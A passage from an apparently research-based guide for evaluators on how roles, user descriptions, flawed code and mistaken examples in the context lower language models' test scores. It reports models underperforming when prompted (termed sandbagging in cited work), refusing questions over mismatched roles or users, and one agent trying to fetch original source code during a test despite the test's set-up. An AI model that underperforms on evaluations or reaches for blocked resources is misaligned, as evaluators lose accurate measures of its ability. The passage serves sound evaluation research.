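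On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. All three weak roles lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points as a young child (interval 2.9 to 16.4). On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained from five expert roles, including 8.9 points as an engineer (interval 3.3 to 14.8), and lost accuracy as a layperson or a toddler. Overall, the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to the school's news site, Knowledge at Wharton.

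The young child's gain has a p-value of 0.005, which would be convincing for a single comparison, but three weak roles on six models make 18 comparisons on this benchmark alone. If none of the roles had any effect, at least one result that extreme would still turn up in about 9% of such experiments. Basil and colleagues treat the gain as a quirk of one model. The losses were more regular and tended to be larger when the role implied more ignorance.

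Two details of the prompts make these losses harder to interpret. First, the default system prompt already describes the model as "a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly". This strong skill cue in the baseline may have left the expert roles little to add, and the prompt also encouraged the model to obey. Second, the child and toddler descriptions mention confusion and false beliefs, so a model could reasonably take them as a request for mistakes. The layperson prompt is a cleaner test of a skill cue because it mentions only that the speaker lacks training. It still lowered o4-mini's score on one benchmark and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on the other.

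An expert role in the wrong field can also do harm. When prompted to act as an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of its 25 attempts at each question, usually citing a lack of expertise. An evaluator who counts refusals as errors would record a large drop in accuracy, even though the model had not tried to answer in those attempts.

Other comparisons show why evaluators need a control when they test a role that implies low skill. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), role prompts raised accuracy, and replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered it. But leaving out "expert" also lowered it, so the drop may have come from losing that word rather than from adding "amateur". *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a colour, often lowered performance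 even in the largest models. An evaluator should therefore try a role of the same length that implies nothing about skill before blaming the word "layperson" for a drop in performance.

### A weak role that changes only the voice

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, by contrast, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) wanted a model playing a pupil to know only what the pupil would know, as a classroom simulation might require. They measured how far models fall short of this. Their benchmark, RoleCapBench, has 1,568 multiple-choice school examination questions, 392 at each of four levels from elementary school to A-level, the examinations that end secondary school in England. The six roles range from kindergartener to university teacher. The main test used three small open models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

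With no role, the models scored 89.0% (Gemma 4 E4B), 91.6% (Qwen3.5 4B) and 85.9% (OLMo 3 7B). A bare role such as "You are a kindergarten student" made almost no difference. Each model's average score over the six roles was within 0.6 points of its score without a role. The three models correctly answered 81% to 90% of the questions above the role's level, and as kindergarteners they solved 73% to 86% of the A-level questions. The roles made similarly little difference to two larger Gemma models.

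The role did change how the models wrote. Another language model graded how well the replies matched the role's voice, and the average marks were between 1.2 and 1.5 out of 2. In one example, Qwen had to find a factor of a fourth-degree polynomial while playing a kindergartener. It wrote in its reasoning that a child that age could not do this, but that prompts of this kind usually call for a correct answer in the character's voice. It then tested the options by substitution, chose the right one and presented the calculation as a puzzle. This is a single case, and written reasoning does not always reveal what determined an answer, but the example fits the flat scores and the idea that post-training leaves the Assistant in charge of the content while the prompt sets the style.

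### Prompts that order the model to be weak

Sarapat and colleagues then tried to lower the models' performance to the role's level. In one prompt, they forbade the model to use any knowledge or skill beyond the role and told it to stop if a question needed more. In another, they told it to answer "idk" to any question beyond the role. In a third, they combined such rules with a prefilled reminder, which is text the researchers wrote as the start of the model's own reasoning. The reminder stated the model's role and that the model would not try to understand questions beyond that role. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

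| | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the role's level, bare role | 84.4 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Above the role's level, rules against advanced knowledge | 51.9 | 65.1 | 80.5 |
| Above the role's level, "idk" instruction | 37.2 | 43.4 | 80.2 |
| Above the role's level, prefilled reminder | 49.8 | 52.7 | 24.9 |
| Within the role's level, bare role | 91.2 | 93.1 | 88.1 |
| Within the role's level, prefilled reminder | 87.0 | 87.3 | 51.1 |

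The explicit limits sharply lowered the scores of Gemma and Qwen but barely changed OLMo's. The prefilled reminder worked on all three models, but it also lowered OLMo's score by 37 points on questions that someone in the assigned role should have been able to answer.

These low scores show that the model obeyed its instruction. The scoring program marked "idk" as wrong, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would get 0% on the questions too hard for its role, however capable it was. The scores are not evidence of imitation-driven underperformance, which occurs without any request for weak work.

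The scores help to separate the two. A child who guesses among four options will be right about 25% of the time. With the prefilled reminder, the models playing kindergarteners got only 2%, 6% and 5% of the A-level questions right, which is so far below guessing that they must mostly have given no valid answer. Another prompt told the models to guess at random whenever a question was beyond the role. If they had fully complied, they would have scored about 25% on those questions, but they scored between 67% and 79%. Together, these results suggest that the models withhold answers more readily than they give wrong ones.

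In June 2026, an independent researcher published a one-day experiment that asked GPT 5.4 for weak work by telling it to imitate an older model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o had answered 105 multiple-choice mathematics problems incorrectly. With an ordinary prompt, GPT 5.4 chose the same wrong answer as GPT-4o on 24 of these. When the prompt told it to consider what errors GPT-4o would make and then answer as GPT-4o, it did so on 52, although it wrote no reasoning before its answer. It switched to GPT-4o's wrong answer on 33 problems and away from it on 5.

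GPT 5.4 appears to have lowered its general level of performance, and to have made some of GPT-4o's mistakes because they are common ones. It was not reproducing GPT-4o in particular. When the researcher changed the name in the prompt to that of another older model, GPT 5.4's answer did not follow the change on 197 (93%) of the 211 questions on which the two older models disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, responded to the same kind of prompt by predicting that the older model would solve the problem, and then gave the correct answer.

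The study was small, and the figure of 52 is probably inflated because it comes from the most effective of several prompts. The count also excludes the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, and GPT 5.4 may have become worse on those too. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that a model can produce plausible errors when asked to. Descriptions of the user are a better test of whether a model does so without being asked.

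### Users who seem less educated

Perez and colleagues (2022) put short biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, and the models answered less accurately for the uneducated ones. They called the effect sandbagging, although the word now usually implies that the underperformance is deliberate. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, suggests that the models imitate their training text, in which questions written like a textbook get better answers than questions full of typos. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, offer another explanation, which is that people who rate answers during post-training may prefer those that confirm what they already believe. If the raters know little about the topic, this rewards the model for being wrong. They also point out that Perez and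 colleagues used one dataset and models that were not public, and reported no score without a biography. Without that score, part of the gap between the two groups could have come from better answers to educated users.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues added that baseline and tested three publicly available models. In one experiment they wrote matched biographies that kept the same hobbies and similar language, and changed only the user's education and country. These are the percentages of correct answers on SciQ, a set of school science questions:

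| | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 hardly changed. Claude Opus lost about 4 points when the American user had little education and 26 points when the Iranian user did. Llama 3 lost between 12 and 23 points with all four biographies, and it did worse for the educated American than for the uneducated one. An evaluator who had tested Llama 3 only with the two uneducated users would have attributed the loss to their lack of education, even though it also occurred with the educated users. Something else in these biographies may have contributed, because Llama 3 scored between 89.1% and 90.8% with six other biographies of educated users, no worse than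 it did without a biography.

Some of Claude's replies do look like imitation, though of the user rather than of a less able assistant. In other experiments, with more heavily stereotyped biographies, it continued the biography in the user's voice. It answered a villager's question about investment with "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters", and replied to others in broken English or rural dialect. It also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.6% with no biography, sometimes because the subject seemed remote from the user's life. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect.

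Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) retested the effect in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* and found no sign that models do worse for uneducated users than for educated ones. They gave six models 750 reasoning tasks that they had checked by hand for mistakes. Educated and uneducated biographies each lowered average accuracy by about 1%, and accuracy was 0.1% higher for the uneducated users. With 4,500 answers in each condition, it is unlikely that low education lowers average accuracy by more than about 2 points on these tasks, though a single model could have lost more. The tasks tested reasoning, whereas TruthfulQA contains popular misconceptions that a model might expect an uneducated speaker to share.

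Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, varied the description of the user and told the models in the system prompt to be objective. Scores still changed with the user's reading level. On a set of biomedical questions, Claude Sonnet 3 scored 40.2% with no user description, 31.0% when the user was described as a beginning reader and 40.8% when the user was described as an advanced one. With the beginning reader, the later Sonnet 3.5 lost only about 2 points on those questions but fell from 54.7% to 48.5% on GPQA, while its score on easy trivia stayed close to 93%.

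Other descriptions affected accuracy in ways that would be unexpected if they acted simply as skill cues. Sonnet 3 answered the biomedical questions correctly more often for users described as having low authority in the field, such as school pupils, than for senior specialists (49.2% against 44.6%). Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, dropped from 31.5% to 14.5% when the user was described as gullible and to 16.0% when the user was described as sceptical.

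Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which telling the model about a user with no connection to the topic had changed whether its answer was correct. In 868 cases the model said it did not know, and in 565, some of them the same cases, it said the question did not suit the user. It took on the user's identity in only 35, as when it declined a geography question because, "as an orthodontist", its knowledge was of dentistry. It also refused to tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli, a reaction to the user's apparent intentions rather than their skill. Most of these losses occurred because the model withheld an answer, not because it wrote as a less able author.

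The way a user writes can affect the answer even when the prompt does not describe the user. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then collected answers from 34 open models. The answers tended to share a request's weak organisation and limited vocabulary, but not its spelling mistakes. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer's quality, on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of about 0.21 points. The study is only weak evidence about scores on capability tests, because the requests were for writing help, another language model graded the answers, and a badly expressed request may also have been harder to understand.

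### Why the results disagree

The effect of a role depends on the model, but neither the model's age nor its training is enough to predict it. Sonnet 3.5 was steadier than Sonnet 3 in most of these tests, which suggests that newer models are less affected. However, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers as the three models in RoleCapBench do, lost accuracy in all three of Wharton's weak roles. Two Gemini models from the same family reacted to roles in opposite ways. All the models named in these studies are assistants, so the results don't show how roles affect base models, where the mixture account predicts the largest effect.

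Difficulty probably matters too. The RoleCapBench models could answer about 90% of the questions correctly, so a shift toward a weaker author may often have left the correct option as the most likely one. The models' answers are less certain on GPQA Diamond, so the same shift could change more of them. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus lost 26 points on easy science questions.

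The wording also differed. "You are a kindergarten student" could call for a child's voice or a child's knowledge, and the models in RoleCapBench responded as if it called for the voice. The Wharton prompt describes a child who "sometimes mixes things up", which is closer to an instruction to make mistakes. Neither team tried the other's wording, so it is unclear how much of the difference between their results comes from the prompts and how much from the models.

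An evaluator can separate most of these explanations by running the same items with four prompts: no role, an irrelevant role, a weak role, and a weak role with an instruction to stay within its limits. Wrong answers and refusals need to be counted separately. If the weak role produces more wrong answers than the irrelevant one, imitation is a plausible explanation. If only refusals increase, the model is more likely to be refusing questions that don't fit the role. If the score drops only when the instruction is added, that shows the model is following the instruction.

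### What to remove from the system prompt

When the aim is to measure the best a model can do, the system prompt should contain little beyond the task, the tools and the answer format. The evaluator should delete any role that implies limited knowledge, including mild ones such as "student" or "junior analyst", and any instruction to answer at a certain level. The evaluator can also delete expert roles, since they seldom help and one from the wrong field may cause refusals. An evaluator who wants to keep an expert role should include it among the candidate prompts and choose between them using a separate set of items. The prompt should also leave out names, hobbies and other irrelevant personal details.

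Evaluators should treat descriptions of the user the same way, whether they concern education, occupation, nationality or temperament. Such descriptions can enter a test unnoticed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point to ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. An evaluator who uses an ordinary account should turn such features off. If the task needs a fact about the user, such as a patient's age, the prompt can include that fact without other personal details.

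Instructions to say "I don't know" need more thought, because some tests measure whether a model recognises its own limits. In a capability test, the prompt should base the instruction on what the model itself knows, never on what its role would know. The evaluator should also check whether the scaffold writes the opening words of the model's reply, since prefilling them lowered scores even for the model that had ignored explicit rules.

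Adding a sentence that asks for objective answers is a weaker remedy than deleting the description of the user. In tests by Akpinar and colleagues, describing an unrelated user changed Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its original value, but by 0.3% when the prompt also asked for objective answers. For Sonnet 3, the added sentence reduced the change only from 89% to 58%.

If the developer will release the model with a persona or with stored information about its users, the evaluator should also test that version on the same items and report both scores.

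## Checking the code the model is asked to extend

Most coding evaluations give the model existing code to work with, and that code may contain far more skill cues than a system prompt does. Faults in the code can lower scores a great deal, but the new faults the model introduces are mostly of the same kind as the ones it was shown. In the one controlled experiment so far, code that was merely untidy did not reduce the number of tests an agent passed. Evaluators should therefore look for specific faults in code related to the task before worrying about general signs of a careless author.

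*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples, but left open why. The examples may have suggested that the author was careless, or just given Codex a pattern to copy. Later experiments vary these two possible causes separately.

### An author's name and a neighbouring function

Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They asked it to complete a short Python function that removes an email address from a database of subscriptions. A careless version of this function allows SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The researchers made 16 variants of the prompt, each with one change, and checked up to 25 suggestions for each. These are some of the results:

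| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names the lead author of a very popular Python library as the code's author | 4 of 25 |
| Names Hammond Pearce as the code's author | 11 of 24 |
| Adds spelling mistakes throughout | 13 of 23 |
| Rewords a comment without changing its meaning | 10 of 25 |
| Asks for a secure method | 10 of 25 |
| Adds a secure database function above | 0 of 18 |
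| Adds a vulnerable database function above | 17 of 18 |

Unlike most cues to skill, the author's name changes nothing about the task. Copilot wrote fewer vulnerable functions under the famous name than under Pearce's. However, Pearce studies software security, so his name is unlikely to suggest carelessness, and rewording a comment changed the count almost as much as his name did. A chi-squared test on 15 of the prompts, excluding the two with an added database function, gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance could explain all the differences among those 15. The experiment was too small to show whether names or spelling mistakes matter.

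Chance cannot explain the effect of the added functions. They also contained a safe or unsafe example of the kind of database query Copilot needed to write next. A more general sign of good practice did not have this effect. In a separate test, Copilot had handled passwords better when the prompt loaded them from outside the program instead of writing them into the code. Pearce and colleagues suggested that good code tends to appear near other good code. But when they made the same improvement to the subscription prompt, 8 of 25 suggestions were still vulnerable to SQL injection.

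### Bugs in the function to be finished

Copilot could have ignored the function above the one it was writing, but a fault inside the unfinished function is harder to avoid. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* tested this case. The researchers took half-written solutions to introductory programming problems and reversed one operator in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus. CodeGen-2B, a small open model, solved 54.9% of the problems when the first half was correct and 3.1% when it contained the reversed operator. The other models' scores fell just as steeply. On real mistakes from programming contests, scores dropped from 24–38% to 1–4%.

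Most of the 52-point loss probably occurred because the model overlooked the changes to the code, rather than because of imitation. The researchers used only changes that made the original solution fail, so a model that carried on as before was bound to get the problem wrong. When they examined CodeGen-2B's failures, they found that its usual continuations had stayed the same in 90% of the test items, so in those cases it had not written worse code in response to the change.

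The test also made the task harder by only letting the models add code after the faulty line, and some faulty beginnings may have no workable ending. A skilled programmer would have gone back and corrected the line. CodeGen-2B solved 9.3% of the problems when given no half-written solution, which was more than it solved when given a faulty one. When a second model first found and rewrote the most suspicious line, the score rose to 24.9%, but the same treatment lowered the score on correct code from 54.9% to 49.6%. These figures are weak evidence about current agents, which can edit the whole file and run it.

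A model can also reproduce a bug that appears nowhere in the prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (*LLMs are Bug Replicators*, 2025) collected 546 bugs that developers had fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code up to the line that had once contained the bug, then compared each model's next line with the faulty and corrected versions. The models' lines were closer to the faulty version about as often as to the corrected one. According to the paper, 44% of the models' faulty lines were identical to the historical bug, although its counts for the seven models give 40% (415 of 1,043). For GPT-4o the share was 83%.

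Since every model saw only one version of each context, this study can't show that the surrounding code caused the errors. Guo and colleagues attribute the exact matches largely to memory, because the models had probably seen these projects in training. Their second dataset supports this for GPT-4o. It contained bugs from 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data, and only 21% of GPT-4o's faulty lines there were identical to the historical bug. The share for Gemma-7B, which had been 15% on the older bugs, did not fall. The researchers also judged each line by its similarity to the two versions, without running it, so some lines they counted as faulty may have worked.

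### Insecure code elsewhere in the project

A coding agent can search a whole repository (a project's files), read what seems relevant, and then write and test its own code. Sun and colleagues studied whether security flaws in the existing code carry over into what the agent writes. They kept the task the same and changed only how secure the related code was.

Their first experiment had 96 tasks, covering 24 small web applications in four programming frameworks each. The agent had to write a new application in a project that already contained zero to five finished ones. The new application did not depend on these neighbours, and the default prompt did not mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each neighbour, both of which worked correctly in normal use. An attempt succeeded only if the new application passed all its functional tests and withstood a set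 of attacks.

Insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average compared with no neighbours. The loss ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the rate by 4.4 points on average, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent tried each task three times per condition, so chance variation between attempts could shift these three-agent averages by up to about 5 points in either direction. The 3.4-point loss is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours is stronger evidence. When the prompt asked the agents to follow the existing style, going from one neighbour to five increased both the gain from secure neighbours and the loss from insecure ones in all three agents.

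The second experiment used 20 memory-safety flaws that developers had found and fixed in five C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Such a flaw lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. Sun and colleagues cut out the code that contained the fix and asked the agent to fill the gap from a short description that did not mention the danger. They tested versions of the project with and without the necessary safety check in similar code elsewhere. They then built the program and gave it an input known to crash the unfixed code.

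All five agents did worse in the insecure version, by between 25 and 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of its attempts with secure related code and 42% with insecure code. In one pair of tasks, from the smart-card software OpenSC, it read a file with similar logic and included the safety check only if that file had one. The agents had to use the surrounding code to complete these tasks, whereas they could ignore the neighbouring web applications. Sun and colleagues suggest this is why the gap was so much larger than with the web applications.

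The 35-point gap overstates how much the insecure code lowered the agent's score. This experiment had no neutral version, because the tasks could not be separated from the rest of the project, so the gap combines the harm from insecure code with the help from secure code. That help could be large, since the secure version showed the agent the check it needed. The scoring was also lenient. An attempt counted as a success if the program built and did not crash on the test input, even if the new code did not do its job.

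### Asking for consistency, care or security

Sun and colleagues also tested prompts that asked the agents to follow the project's structure and style. With this instruction, the gap in the C and C++ tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points, and GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours in the web tasks doubled to 9.0 points.

In another condition, the prompt told the agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. This narrowed the gap in C and C++ for every agent. In the web tasks, it brought Opus 5 back to the score it had without neighbours but did not improve GPT-5.6 Sol's score over the default prompt. All three agents also benefited less from secure neighbours than they did when told to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting better at telling good code from bad.

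A general reminder to follow security best practices also narrowed the gap in C and C++. For GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, it worked better than the warning about existing code, but for the two GPT models it worked worse. Gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either instruction.

The reminder's effect is the best evidence that the agents had not been using some of their ability. When the related code was insecure, the reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 42% to 68%, although it did not identify the flaw or supply the missing check. The agent must therefore already have been able to write safe code in many of the cases it had failed. But the reminder also made security an explicit part of the task, so some of the earlier failures may have occurred because the agent understood the user's request differently.

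### What the agents recognised afterwards

Sun and colleagues then returned to attempts by three of the agents that had reproduced the flaw after seeing insecure code. They continued each session in two separate copies. In one they asked the agent whether the new code contained any bugs, and in the other they asked why it had written the code that way. They also checked whether the agent had warned the user about the flaw before being asked. The table shows each result as a percentage of the flawed attempts.

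| | Identified the flaw when asked about bugs | Said it had followed similar flawed code | Had warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8 | 78.8 | 0 |

On average, the agents recognised the flaw in 69.9% of cases. An evaluator who saw only the first attempt and concluded that the agent did not know about this type of flaw would usually have been wrong. However, finding a flaw in finished code is a different task from avoiding it while writing, and the question prompts the agent to look for one. The researchers asked this question only about flawed code, so it is unclear how often the agents would have reported the same flaw in safe code. The percentages are also imprecise because each agent's result is based on at most 60 attempts.

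The agents' explanations are weaker evidence. They attributed their choice to similar flawed code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases, but an agent looking back over its session can find a plausible reason whether or not it was the real one. The paired contexts had already shown that the existing code affected the result, so the explanations add little on that point. They also don't show why the agents followed that code. An agent could truthfully cite the existing code whether it treated consistency with the project as part of the job or was predicting what a careless author would write next.

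### Copying a pattern or inferring a careless author

If the mixture account is right, insecure code is evidence of a less skilled author, so the agent's work should also get worse in unrelated ways. If the agent is instead copying a local pattern, it should mostly reproduce the flaws it has seen.

Sun and colleagues tested this in the web tasks by choosing neighbours whose types of flaw did not apply to the new application. These insecure neighbours made little difference, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style, and the direction of the small changes varied between agents. In a more detailed test, they made the neighbours insecure in only one way at a time. The agents then produced more flaws of that type, most clearly when the neighbours stored passwords badly, let users reach files outside the permitted folder, or allowed attackers to insert scripts into a web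 page. Other types of flaw hardly changed.

These results count against the idea that current agents infer a single level of skill from a project and apply it to everything they write. A small general effect could still exist, since scores in this experiment vary by several points by chance. The mixture account could allow for more specific kinds of author, such as one who protects passwords but forgets to check file names. With enough kinds of author, though, it makes the same predictions as simple copying. Post-training may also have weakened the inference, and Sun and colleagues did not test base models.

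How an evaluator should repair the test depends on what agents respond to in the existing code. If agents matched their work to the programmers' general competence, any visible carelessness could lower the score, and the evaluator would need to clean up the whole repository. If they mostly copy related code, the evaluator can concentrate on the files they are likely to copy.

### Untidy code that works

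Messy code that works is a better test of whether a model's general impression of the author affects its output, because it contains no bugs to copy. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories with the same behaviour but different levels of tidiness. Both work for SonarSource, and they measured tidiness using warnings from the company's SonarQube program, which scans code for poor practices.

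They created three of the pairs by making clean projects worse. Coding agents copied the same logic into several places, added code that did nothing and merged small functions into long ones, while the projects' tests continued to pass. One of these projects went from 94 warnings to 2,825. For the other three pairs, agents tidied up projects that were already messy. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for 660 attempts in total. The task descriptions did not name any files or functions, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself.

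The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92.1% in the messy ones. Across the six projects, the difference ranged from 6.5 points in favour of the messy version to 5.0 in favour of the clean one. Treating the projects as a random sample gives a 95% interval from about 5 points in favour of messy code to 3.5 in favour of clean code. Messy code is therefore unlikely to lower this agent's pass rate by much on tasks like these.

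Clean code did reduce the agent's work. The agent read 7% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), produced 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. It read fewer tokens in the clean version on 16 of the 27 main tasks and more on the other 11. A company that sells a code checker has an interest in finding that clean code saves tokens, but the unchanged test results do not obviously help it.

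The study is a limited test of imitation. The agent passed more than 90% of the tests in both versions, and on tasks that easy, slightly weaker work might not change many results. Trivedi and Schmitt also ran a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, but left it out of the analysis because it passed too few tests for a clear comparison of effort. They did not measure how tidy the agent's own code was. The agent may have written messier code in the messy projects, a form of imitation that the hidden tests could not detect.

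### Choosing tests that can detect the fault

Evaluators need to distinguish untidy, defective and insecure code because each takes a different test to detect. Untidy code gives the right answers but is hard to read or change. Defective code gives wrong answers, which ordinary functional tests can catch. Insecure code may pass every functional test and fail only when someone attacks it.

A benchmark that scores only functional tests could therefore miss the whole effect that Sun and colleagues found, because an application can still pass those tests after the agent copies the flaw. If a benchmark reports only a combined result, the evaluator can't tell whether a lower score means more broken applications or more insecure ones. It is better to report both the share of attempts that work and the share that are also secure.

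### Checking a benchmark's repositories

The evaluator should begin with the code that most resembles the missing solution. Sun and colleagues used a text-similarity search to find candidates for their C and C++ tasks, then checked by hand that they performed a similar operation. A benchmark's maintainers can do the same for each task and look for the specific fault that the scoring tests detect. General warnings from a code checker are less useful, since thousands of them had no measurable effect on the results of Trivedi and Schmitt's agent.

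If the related code contains the fault, the evaluator can prepare a repaired copy of the repository and run the same tasks in the original and the repaired copy. A known correct solution should pass in both, and the unfinished code should fail in both. Otherwise, the repair has changed the task. The repaired code may also give away part of the answer, so a third copy without the related code is useful where the task allows it. Sun and colleagues could do this for their web tasks but not for their C and C++ tasks.

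When the code an agent must extend contains a fault, the evaluator should tell the agent that it may change existing lines, and should also check that a correct solution is possible under the rules of the test. If the agent is only allowed to add code after a faulty line, a low score may reflect little more than that fault.

The evaluator should check the scaffold's instructions and any style guide in the repository for requests to follow existing conventions. Such requests are reasonable in everyday work, but they made agents copy more flaws. When testing the best the model can do, the evaluator should remove these requests or add an instruction that correctness and security come first.

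Time and token limits should leave a margin. Sun and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for each web task and 30 for each C or C++ task, and counted a timeout as a failure. If an agent needs extra steps to read a messy project, a tight limit can lower its score even though it could have finished the task. The evaluator should report timeouts separately and rerun some of the timed-out attempts with a higher limit.

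If the repository is public, the agent may also remember the original code or try to download it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its C and C++ attempts, but couldn't because the researchers had switched off network access. In 64% of its attempts, GLM 5.3 wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the original code. An evaluator can also block network access, and can guard against remembered solutions and remembered bugs by including some private projects, as Trivedi and Schmitt did.

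After scoring, the evaluator can copy a finished session and ask the agent whether its code contains any bugs. The evaluator should do this for some successful attempts as well as failed ones, to measure how often the agent reports bugs that aren't there. If the agent identifies the real bug in many of the failed attempts, the evaluator should rerun those tasks with a review step before the final answer, and count the improvement only if the revised code passes the original tests.

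## Choosing examples and handling earlier mistakes in the context

Evaluators often put a few worked examples in the prompt before the question, a practice called few-shot prompting. On a long task, the model's own earlier answers can act as more examples, ones the evaluator didn't choose. False examples can lower a score sharply when they all follow the same wrong rule, while scattered errors often lower it less. A model's own mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, though models that reason before each answer were less prone to this in a direct test. Deleting the mistakes from the history can help, but only if the model still has an accurate record of the task's current state.

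### What examples convey

Examples show the model the task, the answer format, the rule connecting questions to answers, and a standard of work. Only the last is a skill cue, so a lower score after bad examples does not by itself show that the model imitated a weak author.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) measured some of these effects separately in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Other changes usually lowered them more. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded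 that examples mostly help a model recognise a task it can already do.

However, random labels are a weak test of how a bad author's mistakes affect a model, because with two possible labels about half are right by chance, and the errors follow no pattern. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, although it still did better than with no examples.

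*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested prompts whose examples were mislabelled consistently. In a prompt about sports, animals and vegetables, for example, every vegetable might be labelled "sport". Across 14 datasets, GPT-J scored 65.5% with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted labels, and on most datasets the gap grew as the number of examples rose towards 40. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the label that the false rule predicted, so it was not just confused.

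The type of error explains part of the difference between the two papers. With 40 examples, GPT-J lost 28 points when the labels were permuted, 15 when they were random and 12 when half were correct. But 15 points is far more than the average loss from random labels in the earlier study, so the longer prompts, the choice of datasets and the scoring method probably matter too. Min and colleagues themselves found a loss of almost 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news.

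A model that follows permuted labels may have understood the prompt correctly, since the examples can define a new task in which the labels are swapped. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored answers against the swapped labels and found that every model learned the new rule on one group of tasks. Scored against the original labels, the same answers would count as errors. An evaluator who wants to know whether flawed examples make a model perform worse should state the task in the instructions, so that the examples are clearly mistaken.

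A language model processes text in successive layers, and Halawi and colleagues also read off the answer it would have given after each one. Accuracy with true and false labels was similar in the early layers and diverged later. When they switched off GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth, its accuracy with permuted labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%. This suggests that the model had computed some correct answers before it copied the false rule.

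The change recovered only 37% of GPT-J's loss. In GPT-NeoX, a model about three times as large, removing the late layers raised accuracy from 45.2% to 46.1%, compared with 61.7% with correct labels. Early layers can provide evidence of hidden ability in some models, but they don't measure it reliably.

### Examples and newer models

Later work suggests that incorrect reasoning in the examples can do as much harm as false labels. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), accuracy halved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a task about dates when the prompt included 40 worked solutions with incorrect reasoning. Earlier studies had found little effect, perhaps because they used fewer incorrect examples. None of these experiments tested a frontier model from 2026, so the size of the effect in the latest models is uncertain.

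For newer models, even correct examples may not help. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples gave the Qwen2.5 models no advantage in mathematics over a simple request to reason step by step. The models tended to ignore the examples and follow the instructions. A model that ignores correct examples might also ignore incorrect ones, but the experiment did not test this.

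In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples lowered the accuracy of reasoning models. They gave five open models example problems similar to the test question, with detailed solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses were smaller on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, between 4 and 8% with three examples. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so its individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

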